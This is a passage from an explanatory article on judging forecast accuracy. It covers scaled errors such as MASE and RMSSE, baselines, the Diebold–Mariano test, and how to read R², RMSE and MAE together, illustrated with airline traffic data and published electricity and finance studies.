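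$$RMSSE=\sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE of the test forecasts}}{\text{MSE of the naive forecast on the training data}}}$$

The organisers of the M5 competition, a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, scored entries with RMSSE. For seasonal data, forecasters often replace $y_{t-1}$ with the value from the same season a year earlier.

Hyndman and Koehler wanted a measure that would work on almost any series. They tried the existing ones on three series: one from an earlier forecasting competition, the monthly returns of Disney shares, and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Percentage errors were infinite or undefined where the actual value was zero. Measures that divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period failed where two neighbouring values were equal. MASE was the only measure that worked on all three. It can also score a single forecast, such as one for a year ahead, whereas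 relative MAE needs several forecasts of the same series to give a stable average.

| Measure | Calculation | Baseline | Source of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | $1-MSE/s_y^2$ | Mean of the test window | Test data |
| Seasonal efficiency | $1-MSE/MSE_b$ | Average for the season | Test data |
| Murphy's skill score | $1-MSE/MSE_b$ | Any stated forecast | Test data |
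| Harvey's $R_D^2$ | $1-SSE/SSE_b$ | Random walk with drift | The data being scored, originally the fitting data |
| Harvey's $R_S^2$ | $1-SSE/SSE_b$ | Random walk with seasonal changes | The data being scored, originally the fitting data |
| Theil's U (1966) | $RMSE/RMSE_b$ | Naive forecast | Test data |
| Relative MAE | $MAE/MAE_b$ | Any stated forecast | Test data |
| MASE | $MAE/MAE_b$ | Naive or seasonal naive | Training data |
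| RMSSE | $RMSE/RMSE_b$ | Naive or seasonal naive | Training data |

Root relative squared error, which Hewamalage and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Lai and others, uses the mean of the test data, pooled over all series, as its baseline. It therefore equals $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ and shares the weaknesses of a pooled R², although its name suggests a measure like Theil's U.

### When the scale misleads

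A scale from the training data can be out of date by the time the test begins. From 1949 to 1959, repeating the previous month's airline traffic gave an MAE of 24.1 thousand passengers. In 1960 the same method had an MAE of 45.3 thousand, because the seasonal swings had grown with the traffic. The naive forecast therefore has a MASE of 1.88 in 1960. A model with a MASE of 1.5 that year would seem worse than the naive forecast, even though its MAE would be 20% lower.

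The reverse happens when a series becomes less variable. If monthly changes halve in size after the training period, the naive forecast will have a MASE of about 0.5, and a model that scores 0.6 will look good even though it is less accurate than the naive forecast. In their checklist of error measures, Hewamalage and colleagues mark MASE and RMSSE as unsuitable when a series shifts to a new level just as the forecasts begin. Ratios that take both errors from the test window avoid this problem, because a break affects both the model and the baseline.

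The usual scale is also too strict for forecasts far ahead, because it comes from naive forecasts of only the next value. For a random walk with normal steps, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. The best possible forecast twelve periods ahead therefore has an expected MASE of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, and the average over horizons 1 to 12 is 2.4. A reader who takes 1 as the pass mark would reject even the best possible forecast.

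Hewamalage and colleagues suggest calculating the baseline's training errors at the same horizon as the model's forecasts. They concede that this is harder to program and explain. Without this change, however, a MASE from a data set with a six-month horizon is not comparable with one from a data set with a two-year horizon.

An almost perfect baseline can also make an accurate model look poor. Suppose an electricity price stays the same all year except for one rise of 1 cent. The naive forecast is wrong on one day in 365, so its MAE is 0.0027 cents. A model that misses by a hundredth of a cent every day has a relative MAE of 3.65, although no customer would notice its errors. Conversely, a very poor baseline makes even a mediocre model look accurate.

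Extreme ratios are most misleading when an analyst averages them over many series. Suppose a model's error is half the baseline's on one series and double the baseline's on another. The average ratio is 1.25, so the model appears to be 25% worse than the baseline. If we instead divide the baseline's error by the model's, the average is still 1.25, and the baseline appears to be 25% worse than the model.

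The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 whichever forecast comes first. Davydenko and Fildes, whom Hewamalage and colleagues cite, recommend a geometric mean that gives more weight to series with more forecasts. But a single series on which the model is almost exactly right can pull the mean close to zero, however badly the model does on the others.

### A finding reversed by the wrong denominator

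Scaled errors are also easy to miscalculate. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared 24 forecasting methods and a plain seasonal naive forecast at a company that runs a marketplace for on-site technical work. They forecast the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers six months ahead, from eight starting dates. The company's existing method takes spending in the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

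They also tested a rule that averages the three methods that have been most accurate for each customer so far. In their first analysis, the rule was substantially worse than always using the existing method. They later discovered that they had divided the rule's root mean squared error by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, while dividing every other method's by its RMSE. Because the MAE is never larger than the RMSE, this made the rule's score too high.

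With the correct denominator, the rule averaged an RMSSE of 0.724, compared with 0.946 for the existing method. The mistake had to inflate the rule's score by about 31% to reverse that ranking. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is already 1.25 for normal errors and is usually higher for customers who spend in occasional large amounts, so an error of this size is easy to make. Islam and Mohammed point out that the wrong result did not look absurd.

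Their results also show why a table of scaled errors should include the baseline. They state that a score below 1 means a method beats the seasonal naive forecast, but that forecast has an average RMSSE of 1.10. The scale presumably comes from the training data, because a scale from the test period would give the seasonal naive forecast a score of exactly 1. The company's existing method scores 1.09, which is slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast despite being above 1.

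The seasonal naive forecast was also too easy to beat for these customers. TimesFM 2.5, a neural network pretrained on a large collection of other time series, had an average RMSSE of 0.831, 24% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. But a simple weighted average that favours the last few months scored 0.850, so the network's error was only about 2% lower than that of a good simple method.

A baseline that is hard to beat for a total can be easy to beat for its parts. For the market as a whole, the company's existing method ranked second of 19, and no method was significantly better. For individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25. The ups and downs of thousands of customers largely cancel out, so the total moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Islam and Mohammed found the same pattern at Walmart, where a similar seasonal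 method was the best of seven for total sales and the worst of seven for individual products in individual stores.

### Complex models against the naive forecast

Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025) observe in *Mind the Naive Forecast!* that machine-learning studies of economic and financial data mostly compare complex models with one another. They tested eight methods against the naive forecast. Three were statistical: ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which extrapolate a series from its own past, and a Bayesian vector autoregression, which forecasts several related series together. The other five were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and four kinds of neural network, including an LSTM.

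No method consistently beat the naive forecast of no change on two popular data sets of exchange rates and share prices. Many of the methods did significantly better than the naive forecast on price indices for the wider economy, which are more predictable. The machine-learning methods also lost more accuracy than the statistical ones on highly volatile series. Beck and colleagues conclude that ranking complex models on the volatile series means little. If none of the models reliably beats the naive forecast, the best may simply be the one that stays closest to it.

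According to *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024), Moosa found in 2013 that the RMSE of forecasting models rises faster than that of the naive forecast as financial series become more volatile.

But the result depends on the series. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026) tested about a dozen methods on data that included shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Returns were nearly impossible to forecast with any method. Machine-learning methods, and hybrids of machine learning and statistics, had some additional success with indicators of banks' condition and with basis spreads (gaps between closely related prices). A skill near zero against the naive forecast is therefore normal for a share price but disappointing for a bank's accounts.

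### Testing whether a gain exceeds chance

A small positive skill can be luck. The usual check is the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, which works with the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each period. With squared error as the loss, this difference is

$$d_t=(y_t-f_{m,t})^2-(y_t-f_{b,t})^2$$

If the model and the baseline are equally accurate, $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. The test divides the observed average, $\bar d$, by its standard error:

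$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}},\qquad \hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

Here $h$ is the forecast horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the loss differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ periods earlier. The covariances matter at longer horizons because one surprise, such as a strike, affects every forecast that spans it. In a large sample, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

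In small samples the test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and comparing it with a t distribution. With twelve forecasts one period ahead, the factor is 0.96. With twelve forecasts six periods ahead it is 0.54, because the overlapping forecasts contain much less independent information.

Sitaula and Opitz applied this corrected test to the averaged forecasts of ten LSTMs. The average loss difference was 79.5 squared index points in favour of the naive forecast, with a test statistic of 1.35. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 59, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 195. Dividing by the naive forecast's MSE of 2,826 and reversing the sign gives an interval for the skill from about −0.07 to 0.01.

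The test therefore can't rule out a gain of about 1%. If the loss differences stayed this variable, it would take more than 60 years of daily forecasts for a skill of 0.01 to become significant. A model whose forecasts stay closer to the naive forecasts would have loss differences that vary less, so it would need less data.

The test works with MASE as well as with plain errors, and Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports Hyndman and Koehler's proposal for this reason. Within one series, MASE divides every absolute error by the same number, so $\bar d$ and its standard error change in the same proportion and the test statistic stays the same. Several other criteria lack the statistical properties the test requires. For instance, dividing each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period can produce values with infinite variance.

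With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Islam and Mohammed pooled 126 forecast errors for the market total and found no method significantly better than the company's own. When they pooled 66,068 errors for individual customers, 19 methods were significantly better. Those errors are not independent, since one shock can affect thousands of customers in the same month. To account for this, they averaged the loss differences over all customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better, but this check could change the conclusion in cases where the differences are smaller.

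The test can also be too harsh on a model that includes the baseline as a special case, such as a random walk with extra predictors. If the predictors are useless, the model will on average do slightly worse than the baseline, because it has to estimate coefficients whose true value is zero. So equal accuracy in the test window is weak evidence that the predictors contain some information. Clark and West proposed a correction for this in 2007. The corrected test helps to decide whether the predictors are informative, but the original test is still the right one for deciding which forecast was more accurate.

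### When the loss differences are not stable

The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the loss differences have a constant mean and variance, and that the correlation between them fades quickly as the periods get further apart. Trending and unevenly variable series often violate these assumptions. The squared errors of the naive forecast of airline traffic were ten times as large in 1960 as in 1950, and the gap between two methods' squared errors will usually grow similarly. The last few years then largely determine the result, and the effective sample is much smaller than the number of forecasts.

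When loss differences are persistent, the test indicates an effect too often. Suppose a model does not adjust to a change in level and does worse than the baseline for months, so that each loss difference has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. For forecasts one period ahead, the basic formula omits these correlations. The true variance of $\bar d$ is then about 19 times as large as the formula implies, and a statistic of 4, which looks overwhelming, should be about 0.9. Analysts can include more covariances in $\hat V$, but estimating them well requires a long test window when the correlations are this strong.

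The average can also hide a reversal. If a model's MSE is 10 units lower than the baseline's in the first half of the window and 10 units higher in the second, $\bar d$ is zero and the test finds no difference, even though the forecasts differed in accuracy in both halves. Giacomini and Rossi addressed this in 2010 by calculating the statistic over a stretch of data that moves through the test window. They use a stricter threshold for significance because testing many stretches raises the chance of a false alarm. A plot of the moving statistic shows when the model was more accurate, and a forecaster choosing a method for next year may care more about the end of that plot than about the average.

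## Reading R-squared, MSE and MAE together

Readers of a forecasting paper usually have a table with R², RMSE or MSE, and perhaps MAE, but rarely the individual errors needed for a Diebold–Mariano test. They can still learn a lot from the table by checking a few things in order, because the result of each check affects how to read the next number.

### An order of reading

It helps to check the formula and baseline behind R² first. Some papers report the squared correlation instead, which ignores bias. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that is always 15 too high, for outcomes between 40 and 60. Its correlation with the outcomes is 1, but its R² is −5.1.

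Even with the right formula, R² still depends on the baseline. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, R² is generally lower with the historical mean as the baseline than with zero. A paper may also calculate skill against a naive forecast without squaring the errors, as *Data-driven Day Ahead Market Prices Forecasting* (2025) does for electricity prices. If a model's RMSE is 20% lower than the baseline's, its skill is 0.20 by that formula and 0.36 with squared errors.

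How to read a high R² also depends on whether the target is a level or a change, since a high R² is easy to get for the level of a persistent series. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) includes a supplementary table on predicting the closing price of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Over 800 trading days, four tree-based models have an R² between 0.956 and 0.984. The naive forecast would score about 0.99 on a random walk of that length, so these scores alone are not evidence of skill.

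The next figures to compare are the naive forecast's errors on the same test window. A model needs to beat them, but that may not be enough. Forthman, Gluck and Kurnaz (2026), in *Snow Changes Drought Characterization but Not Drought Predictability*, forecast drought indices one month ahead at three weather stations in Ohio. For the indices based on three months of weather, their neural networks had an RMSE of 0.63 to 0.68, well below the naive forecast's 0.72 to 0.80. But a linear regression on the index's own last 10 or 11 values did better, at 0.59 to 0.63.

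It only then makes sense to ask whether the RMSE and MAE are small enough for the decision at hand. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, imagine a minister who chooses a rainfall model for its low RMSE. The model often predicts drizzle on dry days, which hardly affects the RMSE. But it predicts more than twice as many wet days as occur, so farmers waiting for a dry day to harvest have little use for it.

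Finally, a pooled score can come mostly from a few volatile weeks or from differences in size between series, so it helps to check whether the scores hold in each period and for each series.

### Four forecasts of airline traffic

The table shows scores for four forecasts of monthly airline passengers in 1960, all of which could have been made in December 1959. The last forecast multiplies each month's 1959 passenger count by 1.124, the ratio of total traffic in 1959 to total traffic in 1958. The baseline for R² is the 1960 mean, and the errors are in thousands of passengers.

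| Forecast | R² | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | −8.24 | 226 | 214 |
| Last value | −0.91 | 103 | 76 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.54 | 51 | 48 |
| Seasonal naive, scaled by growth | 0.95 | 17 | 13 |

The R² column shows that the first two forecasts did worse than a flat line at the 1960 mean, which you can't tell from the other columns. But R² is a poor guide to the size of an improvement. From the first row to the second, R² rises by 7.3 and RMSE falls by 54%. From the third row to the fourth, R² rises by only 0.41, even though RMSE falls by 67%.

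RMSE ranks the forecasts in the same order as R² and is in the same units as the data. Comparing it with MAE shows how unevenly the errors are spread. For the last-value forecast, RMSE is well above MAE because July and August account for 69% of the squared error. In the other ten months its MAE is 49 thousand, not much worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 45 thousand. An airline that cared only about those quieter months would have lost little accuracy by using the last-value forecast.

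None of the three columns gives the direction of the errors. The seasonal naive forecast was too low every month, while the scaled forecast was too high by 5 thousand on average.

The last row looks excellent, but it covers a single year. Here are the same two seasonal methods in three test years:

| Test year | Seasonal naive: R² | RMSE | Scaled by growth: R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.92 | 17 | 0.70 | 34 |
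| 1959 | 0.46 | 49 | 0.70 | 37 |
| 1960 | 0.54 | 51 | 0.95 | 17 |

Scaling works well when growth continues at the same rate, as it nearly did in 1960. In 1958 growth slowed from 12% to 3%, and scaling doubled the RMSE. Over the three years combined, the scaled forecast still has the lower RMSE, 31 thousand compared with 42 thousand. This is a fairer estimate of its advantage than the 1960 row, though it covers only three years.

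### When the scores seem to disagree

**A high R² can accompany an MAE no better than the naive forecast's.** In *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026), a neural network and the naive forecast both have an R² of about 0.987 for the level of the index. The network's MAE is 0.216, slightly worse than the naive forecast's 0.213. The network may have learned to stay close to the last value, or it may predict large moves better and ordinary days slightly worse, which would lower its MSE but not its MAE.

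R² on changes can distinguish the two explanations, because it is clearly positive only under the second. In the study, training the network on returns instead gave an R² of −0.0004 and forecasts that were almost flat at zero. This favours the first explanation, although the result comes from a separately trained network.

The network's MAE on returns was 30% lower than the naive forecast's, but this may not reflect skill. The naive forecast repeats the last return, so its error includes the noise in both yesterday's return and today's. If returns are independent and normal with mean zero, always forecasting zero gives an MAE 29% lower than the naive forecast's. Zero is therefore usually a fairer baseline for a series of changes.

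R² can be negative even when errors are small in practice. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the hourly electricity use of a university building in Delft. Over 566 days, the pretrained network TimesFM 3.0 had an MAE of 16.9 kWh on workdays and 17.9 kWh on holidays, but its R² was 0.910 on workdays and −0.086 on holidays.

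R² fell mostly because actual use varied less on holidays. The standard deviation of the actual values, which readers can calculate from R² and RMSE, was about 79 kWh on workdays and 34 on holidays, so the variance was 5.6 times smaller on holidays. The MSE was also 2.2 times larger, but with the workday variance, the holiday errors would still have given an R² of 0.81. The rest of the drop comes from some large misses, which raised the RMSE from 23.8 to 35.0 kWh while hardly changing the MAE. An MAE of 18 kWh may not be small, since it is about 10% of average use on workdays and 20% on holidays.

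A negative R-squared can also come from a shift in the level of the series. The average error is then nearly as large as the RMSE. For example, using the training mean to forecast airline traffic gives an average error of 214 thousand and an RMSE of 226 thousand.

Suppose a model has an R² of 0.9 in each of two years, but its MAE rises from 10 to 20. If the naive forecast's MAE rose from 15 to 30, the series has become more variable and the model has kept its advantage. If the naive forecast's MAE stayed at 15, the model has gone from better than the naive forecast to worse. In that case, R² stayed at 0.9 because the variance of the series rose for another reason, such as a steeper trend.

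The airline data are a milder example of the harmless case. Using the previous month's traffic as the forecast gave an R² of 0.45 in 1956 and 0.49 in 1960, while the MAE rose from 28 to 45 thousand passengers. Traffic had grown too, so the MAE rose only from 8.5% to 9.5% of the monthly average.

R² and MAE can rank models differently. On 57 test days, Vasulkar and colleagues compared XGBoost, which received calendar and weather data, with a version of TimesFM 3.0 that received only past consumption. TimesFM had the lower MAE, but XGBoost had the higher R².

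| Measure | TimesFM 3.0 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, all days | 20.01 | 22.45 |
| R², all days | 0.768 | 0.787 |
| MAE, workdays | 16.65 | 22.88 |
| RMSE, workdays | 23.00 | 32.15 |
| MAE, weekends and holidays | 24.98 | 21.81 |
| RMSE, weekends and holidays | 42.75 | 29.50 |

The overall rankings may differ because TimesFM's forecasts are medians, which favours it on MAE, or because it has a small number of large misses. Splitting the errors by day type helps to decide between these causes. Both MAE and RMSE are lower for TimesFM on workdays and for XGBoost on weekends and holidays. The overall rankings differ because the 11 holidays produce 53% of TimesFM's squared error but only 33% of its absolute error. The operator could use TimesFM on workdays and XGBoost when the building is closed, without having to choose between MAE and R².

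### Three published tables

*Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (Ghanavati and Mosallaei, 2026) compares ten models of total daily demand in six US states. The test window is 165 days, from August 2022 to February 2023. These are five of the ten rows, with the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) instead of MAE. CatBoost, like XGBoost, combines many decision trees.

| Model | RMSE (MWh) | MAPE | R² |
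|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 8,316 | 1.87% | 0.917 |
| XGBoost | 9,066 | 2.06% | 0.901 |
| Random forest | 11,835 | 2.87% | 0.832 |
| Transformer (neural network) | 21,294 | 5.39% | 0.456 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 22,808 | 5.43% | 0.376 |

The target is a level and the baseline is the test mean. The RMSE and R² in every row imply a test-set standard deviation of about 28,900 MWh, so the two columns are consistent. Ghanavati and Mosallaei give a standard deviation of about 60,000 MWh for the whole period from 2020 to 2023. With that much variation in the test window, the same errors would have given CatBoost an R² of 0.98 and the LSTM 0.86. CatBoost's 0.917 is therefore not comparable with an R² from another region or season.

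The table supports the claim that CatBoost was the most accurate of the ten models on these days. In a further experiment, it still had an R² of 0.864 when retrained on weather and calendar data alone, which shows that it does more than copy yesterday's demand. However, the weather data appear to be observations from the day being forecast, so accuracy might be somewhat lower with weather forecasts.

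The missing number is the RMSE of a naive forecast, such as yesterday's demand or demand on the same day last week. If the naive forecast had an R² of 0.60, its RMSE would be about 18,300 MWh and CatBoost's skill against it would be 0.79. If it had an R² of 0.90, its RMSE would be about 9,100 MWh and CatBoost's skill only 0.17. In either case, both neural networks would have done worse than the naive forecast. Ghanavati and Mosallaei take the Transformer's weak result as confirmation that it is better at preparing inputs for other models than at forecasting. If the Transformer did worse than the naive forecast, a simpler explanation would be that 770 days of data were too few to train it.

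They also find that removing data on COVID-19 cases and deaths raises CatBoost's R² from 0.917 to 0.920 but slightly worsens its MAPE, from 1.87% to 1.90%. Without a margin of error, differences this small are weak evidence either way.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term electricity load forecasting with multi-frequency reconstruction diffusion*, forecast electricity load over the next hour in three Australian states. In New South Wales, R² ranges only from 0.961 to 0.992 across six models, but the worst model's MAE (213) is more than twice the best model's (93). Dong and colleagues regard R² values close to 1 as validating their model, MFRD.

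The row for GRU, a type of network, cannot be right in their table. GRU has a lower RMSE than the Transformer (145.9 against 151.9) but also a lower R² (0.982 against 0.988), which is impossible if both were scored on the same test window. The other five rows imply that the test data have a standard deviation of roughly 1,400, which would make GRU's R² about 0.989. GRU also has the same MAPE as the LSTM, although its MAE is a fifth lower, so a copying mistake seems likely.

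The table supports MFRD's lead, since its RMSE is 15% lower than that of the next best model. But the R² of 0.992 doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from load changing slowly. Measuring that would require the RMSE of a forecast that repeats the last reading, or the reading from the same time the day before. MFRD's skill relative to the better of these two forecasts would be about 0.73 if that forecast had an R² of 0.97, but about 0.2 if it had an R² of 0.99.

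Vasulkar and colleagues include naive forecasts in their results. On their 57 test days, repeating the value from the same hour of the previous week gave an R² of 0.376 and an RMSE of 53.3 kWh. The best model, TimesFM 3.0 with calendar and weather data, had an R² of 0.798 and an RMSE of 30.3 kWh, which is a skill of 0.68. This is much better evidence of skill than Dong and colleagues provide, although their R² is higher, at 0.992.

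The choice between TimesFM and XGBoost remains open. XGBoost's R² was 0.787, and the 95% interval for the difference in daily MAE runs from 5.1 kWh in favour of TimesFM to 0.1 kWh in favour of XGBoost. A longer test, with more than 11 holidays, would help settle it. The use of observed weather is less of a concern, because TimesFM's MAE rose by only 0.17 kWh when Vasulkar and colleagues replaced it with archived forecasts.

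### What a forecast report should state

Baygin and colleagues ask authors to report MAE and RMSE together, with a plot of the errors and the baseline used for R². Aitken and colleagues propose standards for weather forecasts that include relevant baselines, a clear account of how the test data were kept separate, and a measure of uncertainty. For a trending or unevenly variable series, a minimal set would be:

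1. The target and its units, whether it is a level or a change, how far ahead the forecasts look, and what information they use.
2. The dates of the test window, the number of forecasts, and any choices the authors made after seeing the test data.
3. The formula for R², its baseline, and the method of combining series or periods.
4. The mean and standard deviation of the actual values in the test window.
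5. RMSE, MAE and the average error, in the original units.
6. The same errors for a suitable naive forecast and for the best simple method, on the same test window.
7. Separate scores for periods or series that differ in level or variability.
8. A margin of error for the gain over the baseline that allows for related errors. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, for example, resample whole storms instead of single forecasts, because errors within one storm tend to be alike.

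Most of this fits in a short paragraph, such as this one for the scaled airline forecast: "We forecast monthly passengers for 1960, in thousands, using data up to December 1959. Traffic averaged 476, with a standard deviation of 74. The RMSE was 17, the MAE 13 and the average error −5, for an R² of 0.95 against the 1960 mean. The seasonal naive forecast had an RMSE of 51 and an MAE of 48. In 1958 and 1959, our method had RMSEs of 34 and 37, compared with 17 and 49 for the seasonal naive forecast. All twelve forecasts for 1960 depend on one estimate of growth, so we can't give a reliable margin of error."
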